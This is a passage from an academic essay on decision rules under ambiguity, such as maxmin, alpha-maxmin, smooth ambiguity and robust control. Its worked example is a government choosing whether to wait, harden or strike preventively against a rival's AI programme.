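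The government may not need a precise number either, as long as it knows which side of a threshold *p* falls on. At the best estimate of *q*, raising *p* from 20 to 90 percent reverses the choice between waiting and striking, but hardening remains the best of the three options. At 20 percent, the expected loss is 17 for hardening, 20 for waiting and 25 for a strike. At 90 percent, it is 59 for hardening, 90 for waiting and 60 for a strike. The dilemma that Gilboa and colleagues describe is so sharp partly because their example offers only two options, war and peace.

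The critics seem right that a lone, arbitrary probability is a poor reason for a strike. Expected utility is more useful for showing how high the probability would have to be to justify one, and an official who can't say why *p* exceeds 0.30 has no case for preferring a strike to waiting. Nehring (2009) takes a middle position in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*. He shares Al-Najjar and Weinstein's doubts about theories of ambiguity aversion, but thinks a rational person facing ambiguity should look for a robust choice, even if that makes their choices somewhat less consistent.

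### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The example so far sets the loss from a breakthrough at 100. Someone who fears permanent foreign domination or human extinction would put it far higher. If the loss is *L* and *q* stays at 0.05, the expected loss is *pL* from waiting and 15 + 0.5*pL* from a strike, so a strike is better whenever *pL* exceeds 30. If *L* is a million, any chance above three in 100,000 is enough. The government can reach this result just by multiplying probability by loss, without treating a remote possibility as a certainty the way the American "one percent doctrine" did.

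At this scale a strike can also beat hardening. Suppose *p* is one in 5,000 and *L* is a million. The expected total cost is 200 for waiting, 125 for hardening and 115 for a strike. The fixed costs of acting are now small compared with the expected loss, and a strike removes half of that loss while hardening removes 40 percent.

But a strike could itself lead to a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. Let *r* be the chance that it causes a loss as large as *L*, on top of the ordinary escalation already in the table. If *r* is one in 10,000, the strike's expected loss is 215, which is worse than waiting. If *r* is one in 50,000, the expected loss is 135, which is still worse than hardening. A strike can't beat waiting if *r* is at least half of *p*, however large *L* is. The decision depends on the ratio between two tiny probabilities that no one can estimate well. It would be hard to argue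 that *r* is much smaller than *p* if the rival has nuclear weapons.

Rendall connects this problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward makes it worth trying to believe in God. A standard objection is that some other god might inflict an infinite punishment for that belief, and comparing the two infinities would not tell us what to do. Similarly, if a breakthrough were infinitely bad, both striking and waiting would have infinite expected losses. Rendall reports that Nordhaus (2011) warned in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that infinite losses could justify preventive wars over barely discernible shifts of power in the far future.

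Rendall replies that even human extinction would be a finite loss, so probabilities still matter. He would reserve extreme precaution for the few cases where the mechanism is well understood and there is good reason to think one course more dangerous than the other. He counts climate change among them and notes that starting a preventive war is often more dangerous than not starting one. A strike on an AI programme fits his criterion badly, because striking and not striking could each plausibly lead to catastrophe, and the route through nuclear escalation is probably the better understood.

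The economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus had a related debate about climate change. Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) concerns *fat-tailed* distributions, in which outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme. A normal distribution with a known spread has thin tails, but people who have to estimate the spread from a few observations should use the fatter-tailed Student-t distribution for predictions. The chance of a result more than four units above the centre is about one in 30,000 under a standard normal distribution and about one in 125 under a Student-t distribution based on five observations.

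Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines fat tails with losses that grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected benefit of protecting a little future consumption then becomes infinite, and no amount of data changes this. He noted that this might make a separate theory of ambiguity aversion unnecessary, since ordinary expected utility already makes unknown odds much worse than known ones. The theorem qualifies the result that only the average counts, because doubt about how large a loss could be can raise the average itself, while doubt about the chance of a fixed loss does not.

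Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that fat tails alone are not enough for the theorem to hold. The tail has to be very fat, or people have to be extremely averse to risk. He examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and concluded that the theorem would need more risk aversion than people normally show. He also thought that assuming unlimited losses led to absurd advice, such as spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit the Earth.

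In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), which answered an earlier version of these objections, Weitzman agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount. Capping the loss removes the infinity, but the recommended policy then depends heavily on where the analyst puts the cap. He compared climate change with the Cuban missile crisis, when a cost-benefit analysis would also have depended on unknowable probabilities of nuclear war, and people were still right to worry.

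Later evidence has not settled the dispute. Anthoff and Tol (2021) found that two of three climate models did not support the theorem, while the third did if it gave enough weight to the distant future. Their analysis of published estimates could not reject the theorem. Rare outcomes can matter even when expected losses are finite. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) attributes about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5 percent or less.

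Both economists raised points that count against using fat tails to argue for a strike. Weitzman asked how the fat tail of climate change compares with the fat tails of proposed remedies such as geoengineering. War with a nuclear power also has a fat tail, which a government would be choosing to face now. Nordhaus pointed out that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, their size does not affect which policy is best. If a strike only delayed the rival by a year or two and the worst outcome remained just as likely, the strike would add the risk of war to that danger.

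## Planning for the worst plausible probability

A government that averages its estimates acts the same way whether it trusts them or not. The best-known alternative to averaging is *maxmin expected utility*. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggested that people facing Ellsberg's urns know too little about the urn whose mix of colours is unknown to settle on one prior. Instead they consider a set of priors and judge each bet by the lowest expected utility that any prior in the set gives it. Economists usually date the rule to 1989, when the journal version came out.

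In symbols, the value of an option *f* is

V(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E_P[*u*(*f*)]

where *C* is the set of priors, *u* is the value the person puts on each outcome, and E_P is the average under the prior *P*. The person picks the option with the highest V, which is the maximum of the minimums. In the running example the outcomes are losses, so a maxmin government finds the largest expected loss that each option could have within the plausible range and picks the option for which that figure is smallest.

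This rule produces the usual choices from Ellsberg's single urn. The person judges bet II, on black, as if the urn had no black balls, and bet III, on red or yellow, as if it had no yellow balls, so bets I and IV, whose odds are known, look better. A Bayesian could not assume opposite compositions of the same urn when judging two bets.

Planning for the worst plausible probability is less pessimistic than planning for the worst outcome. If the government waits, the worst outcome is a breakthrough, which brings a loss of 100. A maxmin government assigns the breakthrough a probability of 0.40, the highest it cannot rule out, rather than treating it as certain, so it counts waiting as an expected loss of 40.

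### What the axioms ask of a person

Gilboa and Schmeidler kept most of the standard conditions, such as being able to rank all the options, but weakened the independence condition. In its full form, this condition requires that someone who prefers one bet to another still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportions, with any third bet. Raiffa used it in his argument against Ellsberg's subjects when he moved from the separate bets to the packages.

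In Raiffa's second package, a fair coin decides between bets II and III. In their worst cases, II has no chance of winning and III has a one-third chance, which average to one sixth. But the package has an even chance of winning whatever is in the urn, because the composition that is worst for II is best for III, so each bet hedges the other. Someone who follows maxmin can therefore agree with Raiffa that the two packages are identical and still prefer I to II and IV to III, since a bet can be worth more in combination than alone.

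Two axioms replace full independence. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Ellsberg's subjects did not care whether they bet on red or black from the unknown urn, so they should welcome a coin toss that picks the colour, because it turns unknown odds into an even chance. *Certainty independence* requires the ranking of two options to stay the same only when both are mixed with a sure outcome, such as a fixed payment. A fixed payment can't hedge anything, so mixing it in gives no reason to change the ranking.

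Because of certainty independence, adding the same fixed cost to all three options or doubling every loss never changes a maxmin government's choice. If the government grows more cautious as the stakes rise, the reason must therefore be its attitude to risk or a wider range of probabilities.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if using the maxmin formula with some set of priors. Unless the person is indifferent among all options, only one closed and convex set fits their choices. (A convex set contains every average of its members.) An observer therefore infers the set from the person's choices, and it need not match the evidence. Bariletto and colleagues note that a large set can reflect either a lack of information or a cautious temperament.

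Gilboa and Schmeidler also offered a second reading, in which the set contains the distributions that a statistician thinks possible. The rule is then the minimax criterion that Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 for problems with no known prior. The range of 0.02 to 0.40 in the running example follows this second reading and summarizes the evidence before any decision is made. In a real government, the two readings would be hard to separate. An official who had once missed a warning might raise the top of the range and sincerely believe that the intelligence supported it.

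### Which unknowns the government admits

The next table gives each option's expected loss at the best estimates and its largest expected loss if the government treats *p*, *q* or both as ambiguous.

| Option | Best estimates | Only *p* ambiguous | Only *q* ambiguous | Both ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 15 | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| Strike | 22.5 | 35 | 42.5 | 55 |
| Harden | 14 | 29 | 14 | 29 |

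If only *p* is ambiguous, a strike now beats waiting, by 35 to 40. The best estimate of *p* is still 0.15, half the value at which a Bayesian would prefer a strike to waiting. A state with no useful way to harden would switch from waiting to attacking only because it distrusted its estimate.

If *q* is ambiguous too, the result reverses and waiting is better than a strike. When *q* is 0.25, the top of its range, escalation adds 20 to the expected loss from a strike, raising its worst case to 55, and adds nothing to the other two options.

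At the best estimates, a strike is 7.5 worse than waiting. Raising *p* from 0.15 to 0.40 adds 25 to the loss from waiting but only 12.5 to the loss from a strike, which puts the strike 5 ahead. Raising *q* as well adds 20 to the loss from a strike, which puts it 15 behind. A maxmin government moves towards whichever option depends least on the quantities it admits it doesn't know, so its choice depends on which quantities it treats as uncertain.

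For any pair of ranges, a strike beats waiting under maxmin only if the top of the range for *p* exceeds 0.2 plus twice the top of the range for *q*. If the range for *p* ends at 0.40, waiting is as good as striking once the government accepts that *q* could be 0.10, which is a modest doubt about how a nuclear-armed rival would react to an attack. If *q* could be as high as 0.25, the government would have to think *p* might exceed 0.70 to justify a strike.

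A government could easily believe it was being cautious while applying that caution to only one of its two large unknowns. Debate over how close the rival is will naturally produce a range for *p*, because different agencies will have different figures. If nobody has asked for a range for *q*, a single number from a military planner may go into the calculation unexamined.

The government may be unsure of other quantities too. The example assumes that a strike halves the chance of a breakthrough, but the rival might rebuild so quickly that the strike achieves nothing. In that case the strike's worst loss is 10 + 5 + 40 = 55 even if *q* is certainly 0.05, and waiting, at 40, is again better than striking. If preparations might cut the damage only from 100 to 90, the worst loss from hardening is 5 + 36 = 41. A strike (35) is then the best of the three if the government is otherwise unsure only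 of *p*, and waiting (40) is the best if it is unsure of *q* as well. Any of the three options can therefore be the maxmin choice, depending on which quantities the government is unsure of, even if all its best estimates stay the same.

In this example, every option is at its worst when *p* is 0.40 and *q* is 0.25, so a government using maxmin acts exactly like a Bayesian who believes those two numbers. Its choices don't reveal whether it is ambiguity averse or just pessimistic. The difference would show if it also had an option that went badly when the breakthrough didn't happen, such as a deal in which it made large concessions now for a share of the rival's future technology. The worst case for that deal would be at the bottom of the range for *p*, and combining it with another option could work as a hedge, like Raiffa's coin.

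### Giving the best case some weight

Maxmin ignores how well an option might turn out. The *alpha-maxmin* rule averages the worst and best expected results, with weight α on the worst and 1 − α on the best, so at α = 1 it becomes ordinary maxmin. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) traces the idea of using both results back at least to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951.

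Suppose again that *q* is known to be 0.05. The expected loss ranges from 2 to 40 for waiting, from 16 to 35 for a strike, and from 6.2 to 29 for hardening. With weight α on the worst case, the weighted loss is 2 + 38α for waiting and 16 + 19α for a strike, so a strike is better than waiting only if α exceeds about 0.74. An official who recommends a strike over waiting therefore has to defend weighting the worst case more than 2.8 times as heavily as the best. The case for hardening requires much less pessimism, because hardening beats waiting once α exceeds about 0.28 and beats a strike at every α.

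When *q* is ambiguous, even extreme pessimism no longer justifies a strike. The strike's loss then ranges from 13 to 55, and both figures are higher than the corresponding ones for waiting, so no value of α favours attacking.

Bardier and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a person ranks one option above another only if it is better in both the best case and the worst case. When *q* is known, a person following this rule ranks hardening above a strike but can't rank waiting against either. When *q* is ambiguous, they also rank waiting above a strike. Bardier and colleagues show that if people with these preferences must choose between options they can't rank, and do so in a suitably consistent way, they act on a version of alpha-maxmin.

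Alpha-maxmin also has a practical advantage for officials. Farber's *Uncertainty* (2012) recommends it for environmental regulation, as the "α-precautionary principle", because officials can apply it by answering three questions they can understand without statistics: what the best plausible outcome is, what the worst one is, and how pessimistic to be in balancing the two. Farber wants politicians to make these value judgements openly, and worries that experts otherwise bury them in technical analysis. But the third question has no factual answer, so two ministers who agreed on the best and worst outcomes could still disagree about whether α should be 0.6 or 0.8.

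### The one percent doctrine

Governments reason from worst cases, though they rarely write down a set of priors. The journalist Ron Suskind attributed a well-known example to the American vice-president Dick Cheney. In the passage that Suskind read aloud on PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney has just been briefed that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon. Cheney said that even a 1 percent chance had to be treated "as a certainty, in terms of our response", and that the matter was not about analysis or the weight of the evidence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Suskind reported that Cheney would apply the same reasoning to Iraq.

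The doctrine is much more extreme than maxmin because it treats any chance of 1 percent or more as a certainty. A maxmin government plans for the highest probability it finds plausible, so it can still do less if evidence lowers that probability.

In the running example, even the lowest plausible value of *p* is 0.02, so the doctrine requires the state to treat the breakthrough as certain. Waiting then costs 100, and a strike costs 65 if *q* is 0.05. But the lowest plausible value of *q* is also 0.02, so if the state applied the doctrine to escalation as well, a strike would cost 10 + 100 + 50 = 160, making it by far the worst of the three options. The doctrine supports an attack only if the state applies it to the enemy's weapons and not to the consequences of attacking.

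The Washington Monthly's review *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) made a similar complaint. It argued that nearly anything has a 1 percent chance of happening, and that the Bush administration obviously did not treat every such threat as a certainty. It concluded that the doctrine was really a way for leaders to ignore analysis they didn't want. That seems right in practice, because the important choice is which of the many small chances to act on, and the doctrine doesn't help leaders make it.

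### Precaution on both sides

The doctrine resembles the *precautionary principle* in environmental law, which is more respectable. *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty* (Quiggin, 2004) cites a survey that found fourteen definitions of the principle. One version, drawn up at a 1998 conference in Wisconsin, calls for precautions against threats of harm to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect. Many versions also shift the burden of proof onto whoever proposes the risky activity.

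In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) saw the same shift in the American security strategy of 2002, which required "rogue" states to show that they harboured no weapons of mass destruction or terrorist cells, or face possible attack. An AI developer would find this burden nearly impossible to meet. Inspectors might confirm what runs in a known datacentre, but no government can easily prove that it has no secret one, or that its researchers have not found a better algorithm.

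The lawyer Cass Sunstein objects that precaution can't tell anyone what to do when there are dangers in every direction. His *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) calls the strong form of the principle "literally paralyzing", because it forbids strict regulation, doing nothing, and everything in between. The dispute over a rival's AI fits this description well. One adviser says the state should strike because it must not gamble on the rival falling short, while another says it should not strike because it must not gamble on the rival staying calm. Both are invoking precaution, and each can call the other reckless.

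Quiggin replies that people should treat the principle as a burden of proof, not as a formula for choosing. The argument rests on an "incompleteness hypothesis", which holds that every formal model leaves something out, that the omissions usually make a plan look better than it is, and that the error is largest where people understand the problem least. Quiggin's example is an official American study from 1974 that put the chance of a core meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It covered the general type of accident that happened at Three Mile Island in 1979, but not the chain of operator errors that made that accident worse. Nordhaus later used the accident record to estimate a rate of fatal accidents about 60 times higher than the study's.

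If Quiggin is right, the risky option should have to clearly beat the alternative, just as engineers work out the cheapest safe design and then add a margin. A strike that beat waiting by 5 points in a worst-case table would not meet that standard. The assumption that a strike halves the chance of a breakthrough is also the kind of estimate that planners tend to make too optimistically.

But Quiggin's argument depends on people understanding the status quo better than the alternative, and Quiggin admits that in climate policy each side can call the other's course the innovation. Companies that burn fossil fuels would face new limits on emissions, but doubled carbon dioxide would also be new to the atmosphere. Similarly, an attack on another country's AI laboratories would be new, but so would a world in which the rival had transformative AI, so a state that waits is not preserving a stable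 situation. The burden-of-proof reply therefore raises the standard for a strike without showing that waiting is safe.

Other defenders focus more on how the principle affects people's thinking. Sunstein argues that precaution appeals to people partly because they neglect probabilities. According to Farber, the law professor David Dana answered that the principle may help correct defects in how people reason about risk, partly by leading them to produce more information. A government that required a strong case before any strike would have good reason to improve its intelligence on both *p* and *q*.

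### When worst-case planning makes sense

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls worst-case reasoning a "terrible idea" for regulation in general but allows exceptions. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers its use for AI and other dangers, starting from the work of the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought worst-case reasoning suitable when three conditions hold together: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst results of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threats must be realistic.

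A preventive strike does not meet the conditions for planning around the worst plausible probability. It does not guarantee an acceptable minimum outcome, because it could start a war that a state could hardly accept, and most governments care about the peace it puts at risk. Hardening comes much closer to meeting the conditions, since it costs little and could not cause a comparable disaster.

Sunstein asks only how much worse the worst case is and what the state loses by guarding against it, questions an official can often answer without probabilities. With *q* known, a strike improves on waiting by 5 in the worst case and gives up 14 in the best case. Hardening gains 11 in the worst case and gives up 4.2 in the best. Maxmin therefore ranks a strike above waiting in a situation where Sunstein's test would give a strike little support.

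Economists usually object that only an infinitely risk-averse person would use such a rule. Sunstein thinks this objection is wrong when people truly have no probabilities, but accepts that a version of it has force when the probabilities lie in a known band, as in the running example. Sunstein also raises the problem of a limited budget. If a society faces 20 possible catastrophes with unknown odds and 20 serious but lesser dangers, some of them 90 percent likely, spending whatever is needed to remove the first catastrophe may leave nothing for anything else. A government faces many such threats besides a rival's AI breakthrough, and the rule gives no reason to apply it only to that one.

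Quiggin adds that worst-case choice is clearly justified only in zero-sum games, where an opponent gains whatever the player loses and will therefore look for the player's worst outcome. Nature is not such an opponent. The difficulty of building transformative AI does not depend on anyone's wish to hurt the state, so there is little reason to expect *p* to be at its worst. Pessimism about *q* is more reasonable because escalation is partly the rival's decision, but war would also hurt the rival, so it would not simply choose whatever did the state most damage.

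### Who draws the range

The most serious objection to maxmin is that whoever chooses the set of priors also decides the result. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that some set fits a person's choices, but it gives no method for constructing one from evidence. In the running example, leaving out the doubt about *q* was enough to change the recommendation from waiting to attacking.

The rule is also very sensitive to a single extreme opinion. Suppose 19 analysts put *p* at 0.15 and one puts it at 0.80. The average is about 0.18, and a Bayesian weighting them equally would still prefer waiting to a strike. If the government treats the twentieth analyst's estimate as plausible, the worst case for waiting becomes 80. The worst case for a strike becomes 75, even with *q* at 0.25, so the strike now beats waiting. An agency that wanted an attack would only need to persuade its colleagues that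 its figure could not be ruled out, which is much easier than persuading them that it was probably right.

A single prior is open to the same abuse as a range of priors. An official who wants a strike can set the best estimate of *p* at 0.35, and the choice will look like an ordinary judgement. A published range at least shows which possibilities the government took seriously. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic also helps, but it brings probability back in. As Sunstein observes, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has in effect judged it very unlikely.

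A better safeguard is to apply one standard of plausibility to every unknown that affects any option. If a government includes a value of *p* because one credible analyst defends it, it should also include a value of *q* that one credible analyst defends, and do the same for the effects of the strike and of its own preparations. Stern and Wiener (2006) recommend something similar for counterterrorism. They want officials to assess all the risks, including those an intervention would increase, and to submit precautionary measures to a review like the one that already exists for health and environmental rules. A reviewer with no stake in the strike would probably ask for a range for *q* if it were missing.

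Officials can also work backwards from a threshold, as they can with a single probability. If *q* could be as high as 0.25, they can focus on whether any credible evidence puts *p* above 0.70. They may still disagree about what counts as credible, but that dispute is narrower than one about the whole range.

Even when the range of probabilities is drawn honestly, maxmin ignores most of what the government knows. A new report might lower the best estimate of *p* from 0.15 to 0.05 and persuade nearly every analyst that the rival was far behind. But if 0.40 remained even barely plausible, neither the worst cases nor the decision would change.

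## Giving extra weight to the bad models

A cautious government that wants to use such reports can keep all its plausible probabilities, decide how much it believes each one, and give extra weight to those under which an option does badly. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) turned this idea into a rule called the *smooth ambiguity model*.

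### Separating beliefs from caution

The government first works out an option's expected utility under each prior, as a Bayesian would if that prior were certainly right. It then passes each result through an increasing function φ and averages them:

V(*f*) = E_µ[φ(E_π[*u*(*f*)])]

Here π is one of the priors, and µ gives the weight the government puts on each. If φ is concave, meaning it flattens as expected utility rises, a prior under which the option's expected utility is below average lowers the total more than a prior the same distance above average raises it. This is how the model represents ambiguity aversion.

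A person with a concave φ is warier of a gamble over which prior is right than of a lottery with the same odds. In their working paper, Klibanoff and colleagues imagine a manager who consults several experts and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a particular one is the best informed. That 20 percent is much weaker information than a known 20 percent chance in a lottery, so the manager treats it more cautiously.

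If φ is a straight line, the extra caution disappears and the person acts on the average prior, as a Bayesian would. As φ becomes more and more curved, their choices approach those of maxmin.

In maxmin, the set of priors reflects both the evidence and the person's attitude to doubt. The smooth model separates the two, with µ describing the evidence as the person sees it and φ describing that attitude. Two ministers who have read the same intelligence could therefore agree on µ and differ only in φ.

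Klibanoff and colleagues also criticise rules that use only the extremes. In their example, one option has expected utilities of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4 under four priors, and another has 1.6, 1.6, 3.4 and 3.4. Maxmin and alpha-maxmin rank the two equally because their best and worst values match. With equal weights on the priors, their averages match too, but the first option's expected utility varies less, so an ambiguity-averse person using the smooth model prefers it.

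Ambiguity aversion and risk aversion can have opposite effects on a decision. In one example, an investor divides $1 between an asset with known odds and an ambiguous one. With moderate risk aversion and no ambiguity aversion, the investor puts 48 cents into the asset with known odds. Extreme risk aversion cuts this to 33 cents, because holding both assets spreads the risk, while strong ambiguity aversion raises it to 64 cents.

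### An opponent who pays to distort the odds

Engineers developed robust control to design controllers that still work when the model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted it to economic decisions. The decision-maker starts with a *reference model*, the best available account of the odds, and imagines an opponent who changes those odds to make the chosen option look as bad as possible. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) analyses this as a zero-sum game in which *relative entropy* limits how far the opponent can change the odds.

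Suppose the reference model gives each prior *i* a weight *w_i*, and the opponent replaces these with weights *v_i*. The relative entropy of the change is the sum of *v_i* ln(*v_i*/*w_i*). It is zero if the opponent changes nothing, grows as the weights move further away, and is infinite if the opponent gives weight to a prior that had none. If *L_i* is an option's expected loss under prior *i*, its adjusted loss is

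the maximum over *v* of [Σ *v_i* *L_i* − (1/θ) Σ *v_i* ln(*v_i*/*w_i*)]

where 1/θ is the price of distortion. The opponent does best by making each *v_i* proportional to *w_i* exp(θ*L_i*), which shifts weight towards the priors with large losses. Substituting these weights gives

adjusted loss = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θ × loss)]

where E is the average under the original weights.

The smooth model gives the same formula if φ is exponential. Klibanoff and colleagues show that φ must be exponential or linear if adding the same amount of utility in every state never changes a person's choices. The match also depends on relative entropy. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) shows that no other member of a standard family of distance measures gives this formula.

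θ can therefore stand for the government's dislike of doubt or for how cheaply an imaginary opponent can distort its beliefs. The imaginary opponent is only a way of testing a decision, so using one does not assume that nature is hostile.

### The example with two models

Suppose the chance of escalation, *q*, is known to be 0.05, and the government has two models of the rival. One puts *p* at 0.02 and has weight 25/38, and the other puts *p* at 0.40 and has weight 13/38. The weighted average of *p* is 0.15, the same as the best estimate. Waiting has an expected loss of 2 under the low model and 40 under the high model. The corresponding losses are 16 and 35 for a strike, and 6.2 and 29 for hardening.

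| θ | Wait | Strike | Harden | Weight on the high model when judging waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain average) | 15 | 22.5 | 14 | 0.34 |
| 0.02 | 18.4 | 23.3 | 15.2 | 0.53 |
| 0.06 | 25.1 | 25.1 | 17.8 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 29.7 | 26.8 | 20.1 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited (maxmin) | 40 | 35 | 29 | 1 |

Waiting is better than a strike when θ is below about 0.06, and a strike is better when θ is above that. When θ is small, the adjustment adds roughly θ/2 times the variance of the expected loss across the models. The expected losses under the two models differ by 38 points for waiting and 19 for a strike, so the variance is four times as large for waiting. Hardening is better than a strike at every θ because its expected loss is lower under both models.

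At θ = 0.1 the government judges waiting as if the high model had a weight of 0.96, which makes the chance of a breakthrough 0.38. The expected loss is then 38.4, and subtracting the 8.7 penalty for distorting the weights gives an adjusted loss of 29.7. The weight on the high model is smaller for the other options, at 0.78 for a strike and 0.84 for hardening, because that model raises their expected losses less.

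Now suppose a new report lowers the best estimate to 0.05, which cuts the weight on the high model to 3/38. At θ = 0.1 the adjusted losses fall to 16.9 for waiting, 19.7 for a strike and 11.5 for hardening. Waiting is now better than a strike, although 0.40 is still possible and the government is as cautious as before. Under maxmin, the government would still prefer a strike to waiting.

However, the rule does not fully protect the government from a single extreme opinion. Of the 20 analysts, 19 put *p* at 0.15 and one puts it at 0.80. If the government trusts them all equally, the lone analyst starts with a weight of 0.05. When the government evaluates waiting, that weight rises to 0.97 at θ = 0.1, but only to 0.16 at θ = 0.02.

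Doubt about escalation matters as much here as it did under maxmin. Suppose the government also has two models of the rival's reaction, one with *q* at 0.02 and one with *q* at 0.25, weighted so that the average is still 0.05. If the doubts about *p* and *q* are independent, the adjusted loss from a strike at θ = 0.1 rises from 26.8 to 31.6. The adjusted loss from waiting is 29.7, so waiting is again better, and it is better at every θ.

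Unlike maxmin, this rule responds to the size of the stakes. Doubling every loss has the same effect on the choice as doubling θ. A government with a θ of 0.04 would rather wait than strike, but if all the losses doubled, it would choose as if θ were 0.08 and prefer to strike. A value of θ can therefore be interpreted only if the scale of the losses is known.

### When every model may be wrong

Both of the government's models could also be wrong. Berger and Marinacci call this *misspecification*, meaning that the true model is not among those considered. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a rule that treats misspecification separately from doubt about which model is right. The decision-maker starts with models that have a scientific rationale, then adds a "protective belt" of distributions that have none, giving them less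 influence the further they are from the original models. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to climate policy.

A decision-maker with both worries can set one penalty for distorting the weights on the models and another for distorting the models themselves. Hashidate proves that if the two penalties are equal, only the average model matters, however far apart the models are. In the running example, the government would apply the formula to the final outcomes, treating waiting as a gamble with a 0.15 chance of losing 100. At θ = 0.02 its adjusted loss is 33.6, whether it is sure that *p* is 0.15 or is split between 0.02 and 0.40. Disagreement between analysts would then be no reason to change policy, and the government's caution would look just like extra risk aversion.

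The same change makes a strike look worse. If a strike can lead independently to escalation and to a breakthrough, so that both can happen, its adjusted loss at θ = 0.02 is 43.4, and striking is worse than waiting at every θ. The opponent can now raise the chance of escalation even though the government has only one figure for *q*.

Hashidate measures an option's exposure to disagreement as the share of its variance that comes from the models disagreeing about its average result. With *q* fixed at 0.05, that share is about 25 percent for waiting and 7 percent for a strike, though the two options have similar total variance. A strike mostly replaces doubt about which model is right with ordinary risk, so it appeals much more to a government that distrusts its weights on the models than to one that distrusts the models themselves.

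Relative entropy imposes an infinite penalty for giving any probability to an outcome that the reference model treats as impossible, so the opponent can make a listed disaster more likely but can't add an unlisted one. Carpenter and colleagues' worry that analysts cannot list all the dangers of frontier AI therefore remains. But Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if a decision-maker allows too many kinds of error, the analysis may give little useful guidance.

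### How to choose θ

Hansen and Sargent set θ by considering how easily a statistical test could distinguish the distorted model from the reference model. The analyst picks a value of θ, finds the distortion it produces, and calculates how often the test would choose the wrong model. An error rate of 50 percent means the data cannot distinguish the two. If the rate is close to zero, the decision-maker is worrying about a model that the data would already have ruled out, so θ is too high.

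This method has been useful for studying asset prices, where long records exist. Economists had needed implausibly high risk aversion to explain the returns that investors demand. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?*, Barillas and co-authors found in 2009 that modest doubts about the model of consumption growth could replace much of that risk aversion.

No such record exists for a rival's breakthrough. At θ = 0.1, the government judges waiting as though *p* were 0.38 instead of 0.15. If it had data on 20 comparable past rivalries, a test that picked whichever probability fitted the data better would be wrong about 11 percent of the time. A government that considers distortions with an error rate of at least 10 percent could then barely justify a θ of 0.1. With no comparable cases, the error rate is 50 percent for any distortion, so the method sets no upper limit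 on θ. Officials could use proxies, such as past forecasts of AI progress, but their choice of proxy would largely determine the answer.

The smooth model has a similar difficulty. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives it a foundation in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. The outcome of a single rivalry would not reveal *p*, because a breakthrough may or may not happen whether *p* is 0.02 or 0.40.

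An analyst can also infer θ from people's choices. Strzalecki links the parameter in robust control to observable behaviour, which makes it measurable. *The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity* reviews experiments that estimate such parameters or calculate how much people would give up to avoid ambiguity. An analyst could similarly ask a minister what known chance of a breakthrough would be as bad as an uncertain chance that averages 15 percent. At the θ that makes waiting and a strike equally good, the answer is about 25 percent. A minister whose answer is lower should prefer waiting to a strike, even if *p* is the only unknown.

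This question is easier to answer than one about θ, but a minister may have no stable answer to it either. Experiments with small bets would not settle it. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, describe transferring these parameters between settings as an important issue. If a loss of 100 is a national disaster, a $100 bet is worth a tiny fraction of one point. At θ = 0.1 the exponential function is almost straight over such a small amount, so a minister with that θ should hardly care which of Ellsberg's urns to bet on. A θ large enough to explain a clear preference between the urns would make the minister act almost like a maxmin planner when deciding about a rival's AI. A different φ could avoid this, but adding the same fixed loss to every option might then change the choice.

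Economists also disagree about whether the smooth ambiguity model can be calibrated even in principle. Epstein (2010) used thought experiments like Ellsberg's to criticise the model. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that these experiments do not undermine the separation of beliefs from attitudes or the possibility of calibrating them. Even if that is right, it does not supply a value of θ for this decision. A strike ranks above waiting only when θ is above about 0.06, so an adviser who recommends a strike on this basis should have to defend a value higher than that.

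### One family of rules

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, show that maxmin and robust control belong to one family, which they call *variational preferences*. The value of an option is

V(*f*) = min over *P* of {E_P[*u*(*f*)] + *c*(*P*)}

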